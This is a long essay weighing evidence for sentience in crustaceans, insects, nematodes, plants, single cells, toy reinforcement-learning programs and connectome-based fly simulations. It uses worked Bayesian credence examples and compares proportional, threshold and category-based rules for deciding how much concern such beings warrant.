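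Other experiments test for mood rather than pain. Researchers teach a bee that green means sugar and blue means something nasty, then show it a colour in between. In tests like this, bees and fruit flies risk approaching more often after a pleasant surprise and less often after stress, a little like people in good or bad moods. Two leading behavioural biologists have called this kind of test a "gold standard" for mood in animals. Others see the insect results as a reason to doubt whether the test detects feelings in any animal. Both reactions are reasonable. Someone who was sure that flies feel nothing would trust the test less after a fly passed it.

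Dhruv Grover and colleagues showed in 2022 that fruit flies can also learn a visual link across a gap in time. In humans, learning that a tone predicts a puff of air one second later seems to go better when the person is aware of the connection. The flies used a different mechanism from the one for signals that overlap, and a distraction during the gap disrupted the learning, which suggests that attention was involved. People and other mammals learn to blink at exactly the right moment, but nobody has yet shown that insects can time their responses like that.

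Andrew Barron and Colin Klein make the anatomical argument. They propose that the central complex, a part of the insect brain, does what the midbrain does in vertebrates, building a model of the moving body and its needs. On some theories, such a model is enough for sentience. The argument depends on the assumption that sentience comes from the general type of computation rather than the details of the wiring, which many people reject.

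In 2022, Gibbons, Birch and others applied the eight criteria to the evidence on six orders of insects. Fischer and colleagues report that adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight with high or very high confidence, as did adult cockroaches and termites. Both groups met all four neurobiological criteria and the one on learning. Flies met a sixth by making trade-offs and cockroaches by protecting injured parts, so the claim that no insect protects injured parts is out of date. Someone impressed by the examples of unconscious humans will mostly ignore the neurobiological criteria. On that view, six out of eight is more like two out of four, which is still some evidence, and nobody has looked very hard for the other two.

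Fischer and colleagues also point out that when the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds in 1970, the published research would have supported only three of the eight criteria. The evidence on adult flies is now stronger than that. However, this comparison leaves out the fact that people already had good reason to think that vertebrates such as birds can suffer, so a legislator in 1970 needed less new evidence than someone starting from scratch with a fly.

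Birch treats all adult insects as sentience candidates, including species that researchers haven't tested, because they all have a central complex, which has changed remarkably little over hundreds of millions of years. He doesn't assume that beetles share bees' memory, since bees are unusually clever. He also generalizes from a few well-studied species of fish to all fishes, and thinks it would be a double standard not to do the same for insects. He admits that one could also be consistent by being stricter about some fishes, and that another panel of experts might do so.

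### Insect larvae and nematodes

The argument from the central complex applies only to adults. In a fruit fly's last larval stage, the structure is present but immature, and it develops greatly during metamorphosis. Insects differ in how many larval stages they go through, so the fruit fly is a poor guide to the rest. Black soldier fly larvae have six stages, while mealworms have between nine and 24.

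Fly larvae detect harmful heat, but there is little evidence about whether they have more demanding abilities. Birch says only that adult insects are more likely to be sentient than larvae, and late larvae more likely than early ones. He classes larvae as investigation priorities partly because so many people farm them. Insect farms usually kill the animals before they become adults, so we know least about the stage that matters most to the industry. He thinks the companies should pay for the research.

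Nematodes pose a different problem, because biologists know a great deal about them. *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 185 of its neurons in a ring in its head, which many researchers are willing to call a brain. The worm combines information from different senses, learns, and has a form of sleep. It also seems to make trade-offs. It will cross a surface that dries it out to reach an attractive smell if it is hungry enough, but not if it is well fed. The philosopher Liz Irvine has argued that the worm meets many of the eight criteria.

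Birch disagrees and thinks it clearly meets only the first. Biologists have worked out how the worm makes its apparent trade-off. Hunger dampens the neuron that detects the threat, probably through a single inhibitory connection, so a starving worm barely registers the danger and crosses without needing to compare the food with the risk. This is a smaller, real version of the laboratory result we imagined earlier, and it brings the marker's likelihood ratio close to one.

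Discounting the worm's result but not the hermit crab's is slightly unfair, because the nematode is the best-mapped animal and nobody has traced the circuit behind a crab's decision to leave its shell. That circuit might turn out to be simple too. Birch answers that the crab must represent the quality of its shell rather than just sense it, but the crab is inside the shell when it decides, so sensing may be enough. His answer is much more convincing for bees, which choose between feeders they have not yet touched. If someone did find a simple circuit behind the crab's decision, we should discount that result too.

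Birch still doesn't rule out sentience in nematodes. No one knows whether a nervous system can be too small for sentience, and he says he would accept nematodes as candidates if better experiments showed they met the criteria. But so far the worm's behaviour seems to depend on what it is currently sensing, and researchers have found no sign that it imagines or anticipates anything. He classes adult insects as sentience candidates, but for this reason he classes nematodes only as an investigation priority.

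### Plants

Plants grow around obstacles and towards light, and when an insect chews a leaf, electrical and chemical signals spread to other parts of the plant. Some researchers take such abilities as signs of sentience. But a signal is weak evidence of feeling, since our own bodies send many signals that we never feel. Birch gives the example of hormones leaving the pituitary gland.

He makes a similar argument about growth. Animal embryos also develop flexibly, adjusting as they go, and no one takes this as evidence that an embryo without a nervous system is sentient. In animals, sentience results from development and does not steer it. Anyone who treats flexible growth in plants as a sign of sentience has to suppose that sentience steers plant development, though it has never steered animal development. That is possible, but flexible growth is not evidence for it.

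In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could learn by association. They grew the seedlings in Y-shaped mazes for three days, with a fan blowing before a light came on. The fan was in the same arm as the light for some plants and in the opposite arm for others. When the researchers then used the fan alone, most of the trained seedlings grew towards the arm where the light would have come on, given the fan's position. The fan had no such effect on untrained seedlings. If this was right, plants could do something that biologists had thought only animals could do.

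Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, and whoever scored the results did not know which training each plant had received. He did not find the effect, and published this result in 2020. Gagliano's group replied that his version of the protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning, and the dispute is unresolved. But a larger, blinded study should usually count for more than a smaller one, especially when the original claim was so surprising.

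Suppose Ana's credence in plant sentience starts at 1%. She thinks that half of sentient plants would be able to learn by association, compared with 5% of plants that feel nothing. Certainty that peas learn would raise her credence to about 9%, and certainty that they don't would lower it to about 0.5%. After the 2016 paper, she thinks it 60% likely that peas learn, so her credence rises to 5.7%. After Markel's paper, she thinks it only 5% likely, so her credence falls back to about 1%.

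She has lost nearly all of the rise, as she should. Whether she should end up below 1% depends on how likely she thought it was, before anyone did the experiment, that peas could learn. On her numbers, that chance was also about 5%. If Markel's result lowers her estimate of it to 2%, her credence in plant sentience falls to 0.7%. Someone who read about the first study but never heard of the second is still at almost 6%.

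Lincoln Taiz and colleagues made a wider case against plant sentience in 2019, arguing that plants have nothing like the brain organisation that consciousness seems to require in animals. Defenders of plant sentience can say that this begs the question, since a plant might do the same thing by other means. Birch asks them what those means are. Researchers can point to a structure in insects that might function as the midbrain does, and they can run the same painkiller tests on octopuses that they use on mammals. He says that comparable results in plants would shake his confidence. Until then, he counts plants as neither sentience candidates nor investigation priorities.

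That seems right to me only as a statement about the evidence. A person can still give plants a small probability of sentience because of our general ignorance about it.

### Single cells

A swimming bacterium finds food by comparing the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds ago. If it has risen, the bacterium keeps going; otherwise it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. This works through a well-understood set of chemical reactions that would run the same way whether or not the bacterium felt anything.

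Arthur Reber, František Baluška and William Miller nevertheless hold that bacteria are sentient. Replying to the eight criteria, they wrote that simple cells meet them very well if one drops the references to nerves and neurotransmitters and replaces "animal" with "organism". But these changes remove much of the content of the first four criteria, leaving behaviour that needs good experimental support.

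Birch finds the support poor. In a 2021 review, Reber and Baluška based their case for avoidance learning on Herbert Jennings's observations, from the early 1900s, of *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled creature. Their only source on decision-making was a magazine article about random variation in gene activity in the bacterium *E. coli*, whose author had joked that the bacteria have free will.

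Jennings was probably a better observer than this suggests. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena squirted tiny plastic beads at *Stentor* and saw a series of different avoidance responses, much as he had described. But a cell can try one escape after another without learning which one works. *Stentor* is also a large and complicated cell, so even if it could learn, we could infer little about bacteria from that.

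Learning in single cells also calls for caution more generally. Researchers have trained single neurons taken from a sea slug to fire more often by rewarding them for firing. Birch concludes that such simple learning is no evidence of sentience. Someone who thinks that every cell is sentient will reply that the neuron is sentient too. Both sides expect the same result, so the experiment can't help decide between them, and the same will be true of many clever things that cells turn out to do.

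| System | Best evidence | Main doubt | Direction of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crabs, lobsters and crayfish | Anxiety-like behaviour that a human drug relieves; shore crabs weighing remembered shocks against bright light | Weak statistics in the best-known hermit crab studies; some failures to learn | Clearly up |
| Farmed shrimp of the whiteleg group | Nociceptors; an anaesthetic changes their response to injury | Very few studies; a shrunken brain region for learning | Up slightly, mainly by analogy with other decapods |
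| Adult insects | Bees weighing expected heat against expected sugar; flies learning across a time gap | The same behaviour might occur without feeling; few species tested | Up, from a low start |
| Insect larvae | Nerve pathways that detect harmful heat | The central complex is immature; hardly any behavioural tests | Up slightly, and very uncertain |
| Nematodes | Learning; hungry worms crossing a dangerous surface | A very simple circuit explains the apparent trade-off | Up slightly, then partly back down |
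| Plants | The 2016 report that peas learn by association | A larger, blinded study did not find the effect | Back down to about the starting point |
| Single cells | Varied avoidance behaviour in *Stentor* | Chemistry explains much of it; no good evidence of learning in bacteria | Little or no change |

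## Simple programs that pass tests for consciousness

Small computer programs are useful for testing ideas about consciousness because their authors can explain every step, whereas biologists had to work out why a hungry worm crosses a dangerous surface. If a program a few dozen lines long meets all of a theory's conditions for consciousness, then either the program is very slightly conscious or the theory is incomplete.

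### Tomasik's argument about learning programs

Tomasik has three premises for his conclusion that reinforcement-learning programs deserve a very small amount of concern:

1. Sentience comes in degrees, which depend on how many welfare-related operations a mind performs and how complex they are.
2. Reinforcement-learning programs perform simplified versions of important operations in animal brains.
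3. Those operations are relevant to an agent's welfare.

The second premise has the best evidence behind it. Many of these programs use temporal-difference learning, which means that they store a prediction of how much reward will follow from each state. After every step, the program works out how wrong its prediction was:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the prediction for the state the program has just left, r is the reward it received on the way, and V(s′) is the prediction for the new state. The discount factor γ, which might be 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. A positive error δ means things went better than predicted, so the program raises V(s) and becomes more likely to repeat the action.

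Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times and a reward of 10 always follows it. We can ignore the discount. At first the program predicts no reward, so the tone produces no error and the reward produces an error of 10. If the program corrects its prediction by half of each error, it will predict 5 after one round, 7.5 after two, and almost 10 after several more. By then the reward produces hardly any error, but the tone produces an error of nearly 10 because it unexpectedly raises the predicted reward from zero. If the reward fails to arrive, the error is about −10.

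Dopamine neurons in the midbrain follow much the same pattern. They fire in a short burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. After training, they fire at the cue instead, and they fire less than usual if the reward doesn't come. The match is imperfect because a neuron can't fire a negative number of times. The dip seems too small to signal large disappointments, so the brain may use a second chemical, possibly serotonin, for those. But the equation still predicts when the neurons fire, so the similarity is more than a loose analogy.

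The third premise is weaker. Tomasik himself stresses that dopamine is not the same as pleasure. The dopamine burst comes at the cue, whereas most of the pleasure of a meal comes from eating it. So the program best matches the brain in δ, a learning signal, but pleasure would have to match r, a number the program receives. People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine and get worse at learning from rewards, but they still have feelings. Tomasik uses the disease to argue that programs that don't learn might matter too. The disease also gives us a reason to doubt that learning makes a system matter.

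Tomasik also asks whether a program's rewards are good or bad for it. A program could balance a pole for a fixed number of steps and get a reward between −10 and 0 at each step, depending on how far the pole tilts. If the programmer adds 20 to every reward, all the rewards become positive, but the best actions stay the same. It would be absurd if this turned a life of suffering into a happy one. Tomasik considers defining a bad experience as one that a system tries to get away from, but for this program, seeking a balanced pole and avoiding a fallen one are the same thing. He concludes that we should be cautious about running vast numbers of such programs. This difficulty seems at least as good a reason to doubt that the rewards feel like anything, because nothing in the program settles whether they would feel good or bad.

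Tomasik supports the first premise by appealing to evolution. If sentience were all or nothing, then at some point two unconscious parents would have had a conscious child whose brain was barely different from theirs. He quotes an opponent, Torrance, who replies that his own consciousness is an objective fact, whatever moral attitude other people take towards him. Tomasik argues that people who agree with Torrance should still give the programs some probability of being conscious, which can replace the degree of sentience in his argument. This version is less impressive because people can easily concede a tiny probability for almost anything, and Tomasik accepts that further research could bring the programs' probability of being conscious close to zero.

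Another objection is that the human brain contains many subsystems at least as complicated as these programs, and we don't notice them feeling anything. Tomasik answers that they might be conscious on their own, without influencing the parts of the brain that speak and form memories. He gives the example of midazolam, a sedative used for procedures such as endoscopy. Some patients moan or even scream while sedated, and most remember nothing afterwards. This shows that a feeling can leave no memory or later report, but these patients were conscious people with working brains, so the example is weak evidence about an isolated subsystem.

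Even if the argument succeeds, the programs warrant little concern. Tomasik guesses that one learning update in a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than one in a program, though he admits he made the number up. Since a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, he estimates that the programs on a graduate student's laptop matter roughly as much as one insect.

### A program with a mood and a robot with a workspace

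Tomasik describes two toy programs that meet popular criteria for consciousness. One has a private variable called "mood", set to either "happy" or "sad". The program checks the variable and outputs "smile" or "cry". If consciousness is awareness of one's own internal states, this program is arguably conscious. But almost any software can check a variable and act on the result, and the program would run just as well if its author renamed "mood" to "x7". Tomasik does not consider it appreciably conscious.

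The other program is a robot based on global workspace theory. According to the theory, the brain's specialised processes run unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for room in a small central store, the workspace. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it from there, which lets the person talk about it, remember it and plan around it. In the human version of the theory, the workspace is a widespread network in the cortex, particularly towards the front.

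The robot has sensors for light, temperature and energy, and gets a separate reward for each. It compares each reward with its past average and broadcasts to the rest of its program the one that differs most. If the averages are 6, 5 and 7 and the current rewards are 5, 5 and 2, it broadcasts the energy reward. The broadcast changes the robot's behaviour, and the robot saves the episode in a log and can report it later. If this is consciousness, then a reward far below average would be pain and one far above average would be pleasure.

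Most people would say the robot feels nothing. Tomasik thinks it is marginally sentient, and would think so even if it were only software with no body or display.

### Networks of a few neurons

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) showed in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that very simple systems meet the conditions of several theories of consciousness. Two neurons connected to each other are enough for theories based on recurrent processing, in which signals travel back as well as forward. Three neurons firing in step are enough for theories based on synchrony. A theory about competing neurons that settle into a stable state requires seven neurons, and one about the complexity of a network's connections requires nine. A thermostat, which links a sensor to a switch, meets the basic condition of theories based on perception and action.

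Adding the obvious further conditions to a theory of consciousness does little to exclude very simple systems. A few extra neurons are enough to model attention. A pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 faster than most people can, presumably without being conscious, so requiring skill at thinking doesn't help much either. Nor does requiring more neurons, because if three neurons in a row are not conscious, there is no obvious reason why ten billion in a row would be. Herzog and colleagues conclude that features such as recurrence and complexity are probably necessary for consciousness, but not sufficient.

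Global workspace theory has the same problem. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes a network that meets the theory's functional criteria with just two outer neurons and a small recurrent workspace. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) explains that so many theories have this problem because scientists prefer simple theories, and a simple system can satisfy a theory that lists only a few simple functions.

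### Accept, tighten or discount

One response is to accept that the tiny system is slightly conscious, as Tomasik does. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) accepts the same implication of its own theory, provided the system also has sensors, a way to act and rewards. Albantakis is somewhat sympathetic to this response. She argues that any complete theory of consciousness must imply that some simplest possible system is conscious, and that our discomfort with this implication does not refute the theory.

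It is hard to know how many conscious systems there are. Herzog and colleagues ask what happens when someone connects two conscious networks of three neurons each. There might then be one consciousness, two, or a new one for every loop of neurons. Our brains contain vast numbers of small loops, but each of us seems to have a single stream of experience. On the 2023 theory, every complete copy of the right organisation is separately conscious, and a normal brain seems to contain only one copy. This answer is coherent but relies on the organisation being complicated enough to be rare.

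Theorists can also make a theory stricter. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) sets out formal criteria for how a system is organised internally and how it would respond if someone interfered with its parts. A lookup table, which only retrieves stored answers, fails these criteria, while a small network that settles into stored patterns passes. The paper still denies that this network is a plausible candidate for consciousness, because it lacks a model of itself, information available throughout the system, and continuity over time.

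These additions are reasonable, but programmers can build simple versions of them too. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, gave small agents in a grid world a workspace with four slots of 16 numbers each. Some agents also had a self-model that monitored the workspace and the agent's intended actions. When Phua disabled the self-model, an agent performed its task about as well as before, but its confidence no longer tracked whether it was right. This resembles blindsight, in which people respond accurately to things they say they cannot see. Disabling the workspace caused a collapse in the signs that information was available across the agent.

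Both results fit leading theories of consciousness, but Phua states that the agents are not conscious. His study covers only whether information is available for use, and he doesn't claim that any of these features produce experience. So anyone who adds a workspace and a self-model to a theory's requirements will soon have to add more. Albantakis thinks this becomes unscientific when the new condition, such as a minimum size, explains nothing and only excludes an awkward case. A good extra condition would also help explain something about human consciousness.

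Someone who is confident that a toy program feels nothing can instead give less weight to the marker it meets. In the earlier example, 60% of sentient systems and 20% of non-sentient ones had a marker, and finding it raised a worm's probability of sentience from 5% to 13.6%. Suppose toy programs persuade us that 50% of non-sentient systems have the marker. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 1.2, and finding the marker raises the probability only to 5.9%. Out of 1,000 such species, 30 of the 50 sentient ones would have the marker, but so would 475 of the other 950. Failing to find it also matters less, lowering the probability to 4% instead of 2.6%.

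This also affects insects. Bees weigh expected heat against expected sugar, and a program could do the same by subtracting one number from another. Suppose we started with a 20% credence in bee sentience and raised it to 43% by giving the bees' trade-off the original likelihood ratio of 3. With a ratio of 1.2, our credence should be only 23%, even though we have learned nothing new about bees.

That correction would be too large if it came only from counting programs. Writing a million programs that make trade-offs would not make bees any less likely to feel pain. We need to estimate how often an animal like a bee would make such trade-offs if it felt nothing. A toy program is some evidence about this, because it shows that the ability needs very little machinery, so evolution might have produced it without producing feeling. But a bee's brain may make trade-offs quite differently from the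 program. If we estimate that 35% of non-sentient insects would make trade-offs, our credence that bees are sentient should be 30%.

The same reasoning applies to crabs and mice. There can still be good reason to think mice are sentient, because they share so much of our anatomy and evolutionary history, but their trade-offs alone should count as weaker evidence than before. Someone who discounts the marker only in animals whose sentience they already doubted has not followed the evidence. Tomasik has less reason to discount it, since he thinks a toy program that meets a marker may be slightly sentient.

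### Markers that someone built in

A marker is even weaker evidence of consciousness when someone deliberately built it into the system. In the mirror test, researchers put a spot of dye on an animal's face and see whether the animal uses its reflection to find and touch the spot. Tomasik points out that a robot could pass if it were programmed to detect dye spots and raise its hand. He compares this to Campbell's law, the principle that people corrupt a measure once decisions depend on it.

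If a competent programmer sets out to give a system some marker of sentience, the system will have that marker whether or not it is sentient. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the marker is no evidence either way.

Markers that nobody planned don't have this problem. Richard Sutton published his work on temporal-difference learning in 1988, nine years before the dopamine study that Tomasik cites for the parallel, so he couldn't have copied that result, although he did draw on theories of animal learning. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who found something that behaves like a global workspace inside a large language model. They found it only within a single pass through the model's layers, so it lacks the feedback that several theories require, but it is still better evidence than a workspace that researchers built in themselves.

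A marker of sentience is weaker evidence when someone designed it into a system, but that doesn't mean artificial systems matter less because people made them. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* that if an artificial life form had moral standing, its creators might have special obligations to it, like those of a parent to a child or an owner to a pet.

On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik recommends using many different tests. This helps with trivial programs, since a robot that can only touch dye spots will fail nearly everything else. ELIZA scored very low on the Digital Consciousness Model, which uses many indicators. But a designer who knows the list of tests can add a separate piece of code for each one. Ten markers added this way would give us no more reason to think the program is sentient, even though ten independent markers could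 make a worm's sentience almost certain. It would be better to use tests that the designer didn't know about, and to check whether the system passes them with general abilities or with a special trick for each.

Even tests designed in good faith can mislead, because features that accompany consciousness in animals may have little to do with it elsewhere. Tomasik gives intelligence as an example, and Phua found another. When doctors stimulate a human brain with a magnetic pulse, the response is more complex if the person is conscious than if they are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Phua applied a similar measure to his agents and expected that the ones with a workspace might score higher, but they scored lower than simpler agents.

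Some researchers avoid building markers of consciousness into their systems. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), two agents communicate using seven tokens in episodes of ten steps. The researchers gave the agents no concept of self-awareness, but report that the demands of the task produced three structural preconditions for self-reference. This reduces the worry that such markers appear only because someone designed them in. However, if such a small world can produce these features, many non-sentient systems probably have them too.

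*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) proposes a test of its own criteria for consciousness. Researchers would place learning agents in a simulated world with hazards and chances to repair themselves, then check whether the agents react less to effects they caused than to outside disturbances. If agents built to meet the criteria did not behave this way, that would count against the criteria. If they did, the result would be harder to interpret, because an agent can distinguish its own effects from outside disturbances without feeling anything.

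### Copies of worm and fly brains

A program can also have markers because someone copied them from an animal. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulation of an adult fruit fly's brain based on a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, and it is linked to a virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain model and back. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom when imaginary dust builds up on its antennae, and then eats.

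Some of the publicity went further than this description. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that Eon Systems announced it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported a claim of complete emulation. The company's technical account is more careful. The team combined existing models of the brain and body and chose many of the links between them by hand. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The simulated visual system hardly affects what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are mostly missing. The company calls the result a platform for research and demonstration, and does not claim that it feels anything.

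*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such behaviour can be by connecting a worm's brain to a fly's body. The researchers simulated the nervous system of *C. elegans* and connected the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons of any kind. All the learning took place in the added network. The researchers call the model biologically meaningless and say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain.

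The Eon fly's makers connected many of its neurons according to what biologists know about real flies, so it is not meaningless in this way. But we can still learn little about its brain model from its realistic walking, because the trained controllers produce the leg movements. Its anatomy is more interesting because the connectome includes the central complex, the structure behind Birch's case that adult insects are sentience candidates. Someone who thinks the right general type of computation is enough for sentience therefore has to ask whether the copy performs it. It may well not, because it has simplified neurons and almost no internal state.

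A better test would be to add hunger and learning to the simulated fly and see whether it weighs heat against sugar without being trained to. If it did, researchers could trace how. They might find the complicated model of body and surroundings that some theories of insect sentience require, or a single inhibitory connection like the worm's. In the second case, we should also think it less likely that real flies are sentient.

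## Rules for turning a probability into a degree of concern

A hypothetical laboratory kills thousands of worms a week by drying them out, and its manager could pay for an anaesthetic to use first. She initially thinks there is a 5% chance that this species is sentient. Then researchers find a marker in it, and her credence rises to 13.6%. A year later she concludes from some toy programs that the marker is common in systems that feel nothing, and her credence falls to 5.9% (these figures are from the earlier worm example). She has responded correctly to the evidence each time, but she can't use Bayes' rule alone to decide whether to buy the anaesthetic.

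She needs another rule to turn that probability into a degree of concern. She could make her concern proportional to the probability, ignore the worms until the probability passes a set level, or follow Birch and sort systems into categories that require different actions.

### Concern in proportion to probability

Suppose a sentient worm has a thousandth of a human's moral weight. Multiplying that weight by the probability that worms are sentient gives each worm an expected weight of 50 millionths of a human's at first, 136 millionths after the marker, and 59 millionths after the toy programs. Every finding changes the expected weight somewhat, and a small error in the probability causes only a small error in how much to care.

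What the manager does can still change abruptly, because she has to either buy the anaesthetic or not. Say that it costs C, and that it would prevent an amount of harm H if the worms are sentient. It is worth buying when

probability of sentience × H > C

The threshold for each decision depends on its stakes. At a probability of 5%, the harm has to be more than 20 times the cost to justify buying the anaesthetic. At 13.6% it has to be more than about 7 times the cost, and at 5.9% more than about 17 times. If the harm is ten times the cost, she should start buying the anaesthetic after the first finding and stop after the second, just as she would with a 10% threshold. If the harm is 100 times the cost, she should buy it throughout, and if it is only five times the cost, she should never buy it.

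This method needs numbers that nobody knows. The thousandth is invented, and Birch points out that people have their own probabilities for these cases but don't agree on precise ones. He also doubts that such a calculation can settle a public decision, because people's values conflict and there is no uncontroversial common scale for comparing them. If the manager can't tell whether her credence should be 5% or 0.5%, she doesn't know within a factor of ten how much a worm should count. In a large enough population, even a tiny probability produces an enormous total.

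### Thresholds, high and low

With a 10% threshold, the worms get no consideration when their probability of sentience is 5%, some when it rises to 13.6%, and none again when it falls to 5.9%. Under one version of the rule, the manager treats worms above the threshold as though they were certainly sentient, so at 13.6% each worm counts for more than seven times its expected weight. Under another, she multiplies each worm's weight by the probability, which makes the jump at the threshold smaller.

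A threshold is easy to apply, and people can plan around it because most findings don't move a system across it. Lawmakers need something like a threshold, since an animal welfare act either covers an animal or doesn't. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for the stakes, so at 5.9% the manager would turn down an anaesthetic even if it were almost free.

McClelland raises a further problem. If a reasonable estimate for the worms could be anywhere between 4% and 35%, nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold they are on. He thinks this defeats attempts to base precautions for AI on a probability of sentience. The problem is serious for systems near the threshold but matters much less for those far from it.

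In *The Moral Circle* (2025), as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe it, Sebo argues that we should give some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering. We are uncertain about both the science and the ethics, but he thinks all mainstream moral views favour reducing harm, and ignoring a being that might matter risks harming it. Similarly, drivers slow down outside a school even though the chance that a child will run out on any given occasion is tiny. According to Mikeda's *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), Sebo and Robert Long have suggested that a probability of around 1 in 1,000 is enough when the potential harm is severe.

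The worms stay above that threshold throughout, so the rule is very stable for them. The jump now happens to systems with probabilities near 0.1%, perhaps bacteria or small programs, and it is even harder to tell 0.05% from 0.2% than 5% from 13%.

One of Sebo's chapters is titled "If you might matter, we should assume you do". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that he means this literally. A one in a trillion chance of harm is too small to treat as a certainty, and some possible harms exclude each other, since a victim can't both die now and feel pain later. Sebo is neutral between assuming that a possible harm will happen and multiplying the harm by its probability. He says that he needn't devote his life to the microbes in his body, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it unclear what justifies this exception. His principle is easier to accept if it only determines which beings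 we have to consider, but then it doesn't specify how much any of them should count.

### A threshold for evidence

A threshold can apply to the evidence instead of to a probability. An animal qualifies for protection under the 2021 review's checklist if there is high confidence that it meets at least five of the eight criteria. Fischer and colleagues defend this threshold by pointing out that American law began to protect birds in 1970 on weaker evidence.

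They answer the objection that legislators already had good reason to think birds could suffer by arguing that this was much less obvious at the time. Behaviourism, which discouraged psychologists from talking about inner experience, was still influential, and many people believed that consciousness requires a neocortex or language. This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because people can find it natural to think that a bird suffers without knowing any of the science.

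A bigger problem with the comparison is that the 1970 amendment left out birds used in research and farming, so it avoided the most expensive cases. It is a good precedent for taking cheap precautions on thin evidence, but not expensive ones. Fischer and colleagues agree that precautions should require minimal evidence when they cost almost nothing and more when they cost a lot. That makes their threshold behave more like expected weight.

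They also suggest three revisions, which are meant to reduce the number of insentient animals that qualify without excluding many sentient ones.

They first propose that good evidence that an animal lacks a trait should weaken the case for precaution. At present an animal scores zero on a criterion whether it failed the test or was never tested. More research can therefore raise its total but can hardly ever lower it, unless someone discredits an earlier positive result. This is the same mistake as ignoring null results. They know of one relevant insect study, on whether injured members of the order that includes bees, wasps and ants seek out painkillers, so the change would make little difference for the insects reviewed so far.

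Second, the criteria could have different weights. Valuing painkillers might be worth two points and associative learning one, with strong evidence earning full points and weak evidence a quarter of them. If the evidence were weak for the first and strong for the second, an animal would score 1.5 out of 3. New studies would change the total in smaller steps, although the animal would still have to reach a threshold score.

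The third revision takes account of evolution. Nobody has looked for nociceptors in fleas or scorpionflies, so both get the lowest rating. But they are the closest relatives of flies, and every insect studied so far has some of the genes for detecting harmful stimuli, so we can reasonably infer that fleas and scorpionflies have them too. Other traits are gained and lost more often. In one subfamily of bees, highly social living evolved three times, and species may have returned to a solitary life as many as twelve times. If a trait linked to sentience changed that often, finding it in a few bees would be weak evidence that the rest have it.

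Fischer and colleagues expect these changes to affect which precautions insects should get, but not whether they should get any. Even if some insects lost their claim to legal protection, people would still have moral reasons to be careful with them, because justifying a moral norm takes less evidence than justifying a law that binds everyone.

### Birch's categories

Birch asks what people should do instead of how probable sentience is. His sentience candidates are systems that might realistically be sentient, that people know enough about to design precautions, and whose possible sentience would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions affecting them. Investigation priorities are systems that might meet this standard after more research.

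The word "irresponsible" makes this partly a value judgement, as Birch admits. He doesn't require sentience to be likely, and he thinks 40%, the minimum for a "realistic possibility" on a scale British officials use, is too high. But being unable to rule sentience out is not enough either, because at present we can't rule it out for anything. For example, some people believe that any living tissue can be sentient. Birch thinks courts are right to ignore that belief when they decide cases about taking organs from brain-dead donors, which saves many lives.

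His first principle is the duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, such as torturing an animal for fun. It is also gratuitous if the activity is defensible, as farming may be, but people take too few precautions. His second principle is that a decision that risks making a sentience candidate suffer is reckless or negligent if the people making it don't consider what precautions would be proportionate. People will disagree about which precautions are proportionate, but they should not leave the question open indefinitely.

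A cook who boils crabs alive is negligent if he has never looked into whether they might feel it, and reckless if he knows the evidence but refuses to take proportionate steps. His own belief that crabs feel nothing does not excuse him.

Birch would have panels of citizens apply four tests to decide whether a precaution is proportionate. The precaution must be permissible in principle, reduce the risk enough, do no more harm than is reasonably necessary, and be consistent with how people deal with other risks. There may be no precaution that passes. For example, Birch says that if new evidence made dust mites sentience candidates, we might still find no way of helping them that passes the tests.

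Birch would probably class the manager's worms as an investigation priority at the start, like other nematodes. One new marker is unlikely to make them candidates, so they would stay where they are through both findings, and she would not have to buy the anaesthetic. If a panel of experts did promote them at 13.6%, she would have to consider buying it. If the panel later moved them back, this duty would lapse, but the reason for more research would remain. The categories don't change how much a worm's pain would matter if it felt any.

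These categories are more stable than a 10% threshold, but the level of concern still jumps at the boundaries between them, and experts have to decide where those boundaries go. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why Birch dismisses the view that plants and bacteria are sentient as speculative, but takes seriously the theories that connect sentience with the midbrain, which support his case for insects. He can reply that the midbrain theories have more evidence, but how much more they need to be taken seriously is still a matter of judgement.

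Another drawback is that an animal can fail to qualify as a candidate simply because nobody has studied it. Birch accepts this because precautions designed without evidence would be guesswork and might not help the animal. To limit the harm, he proposes that companies should need a licence to farm any investigation priority that has no welfare regulations yet. To get one, they would have to agree to a code of good practice and pay for any research the code required.

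### Is it worse to overlook sentience or to imagine it?

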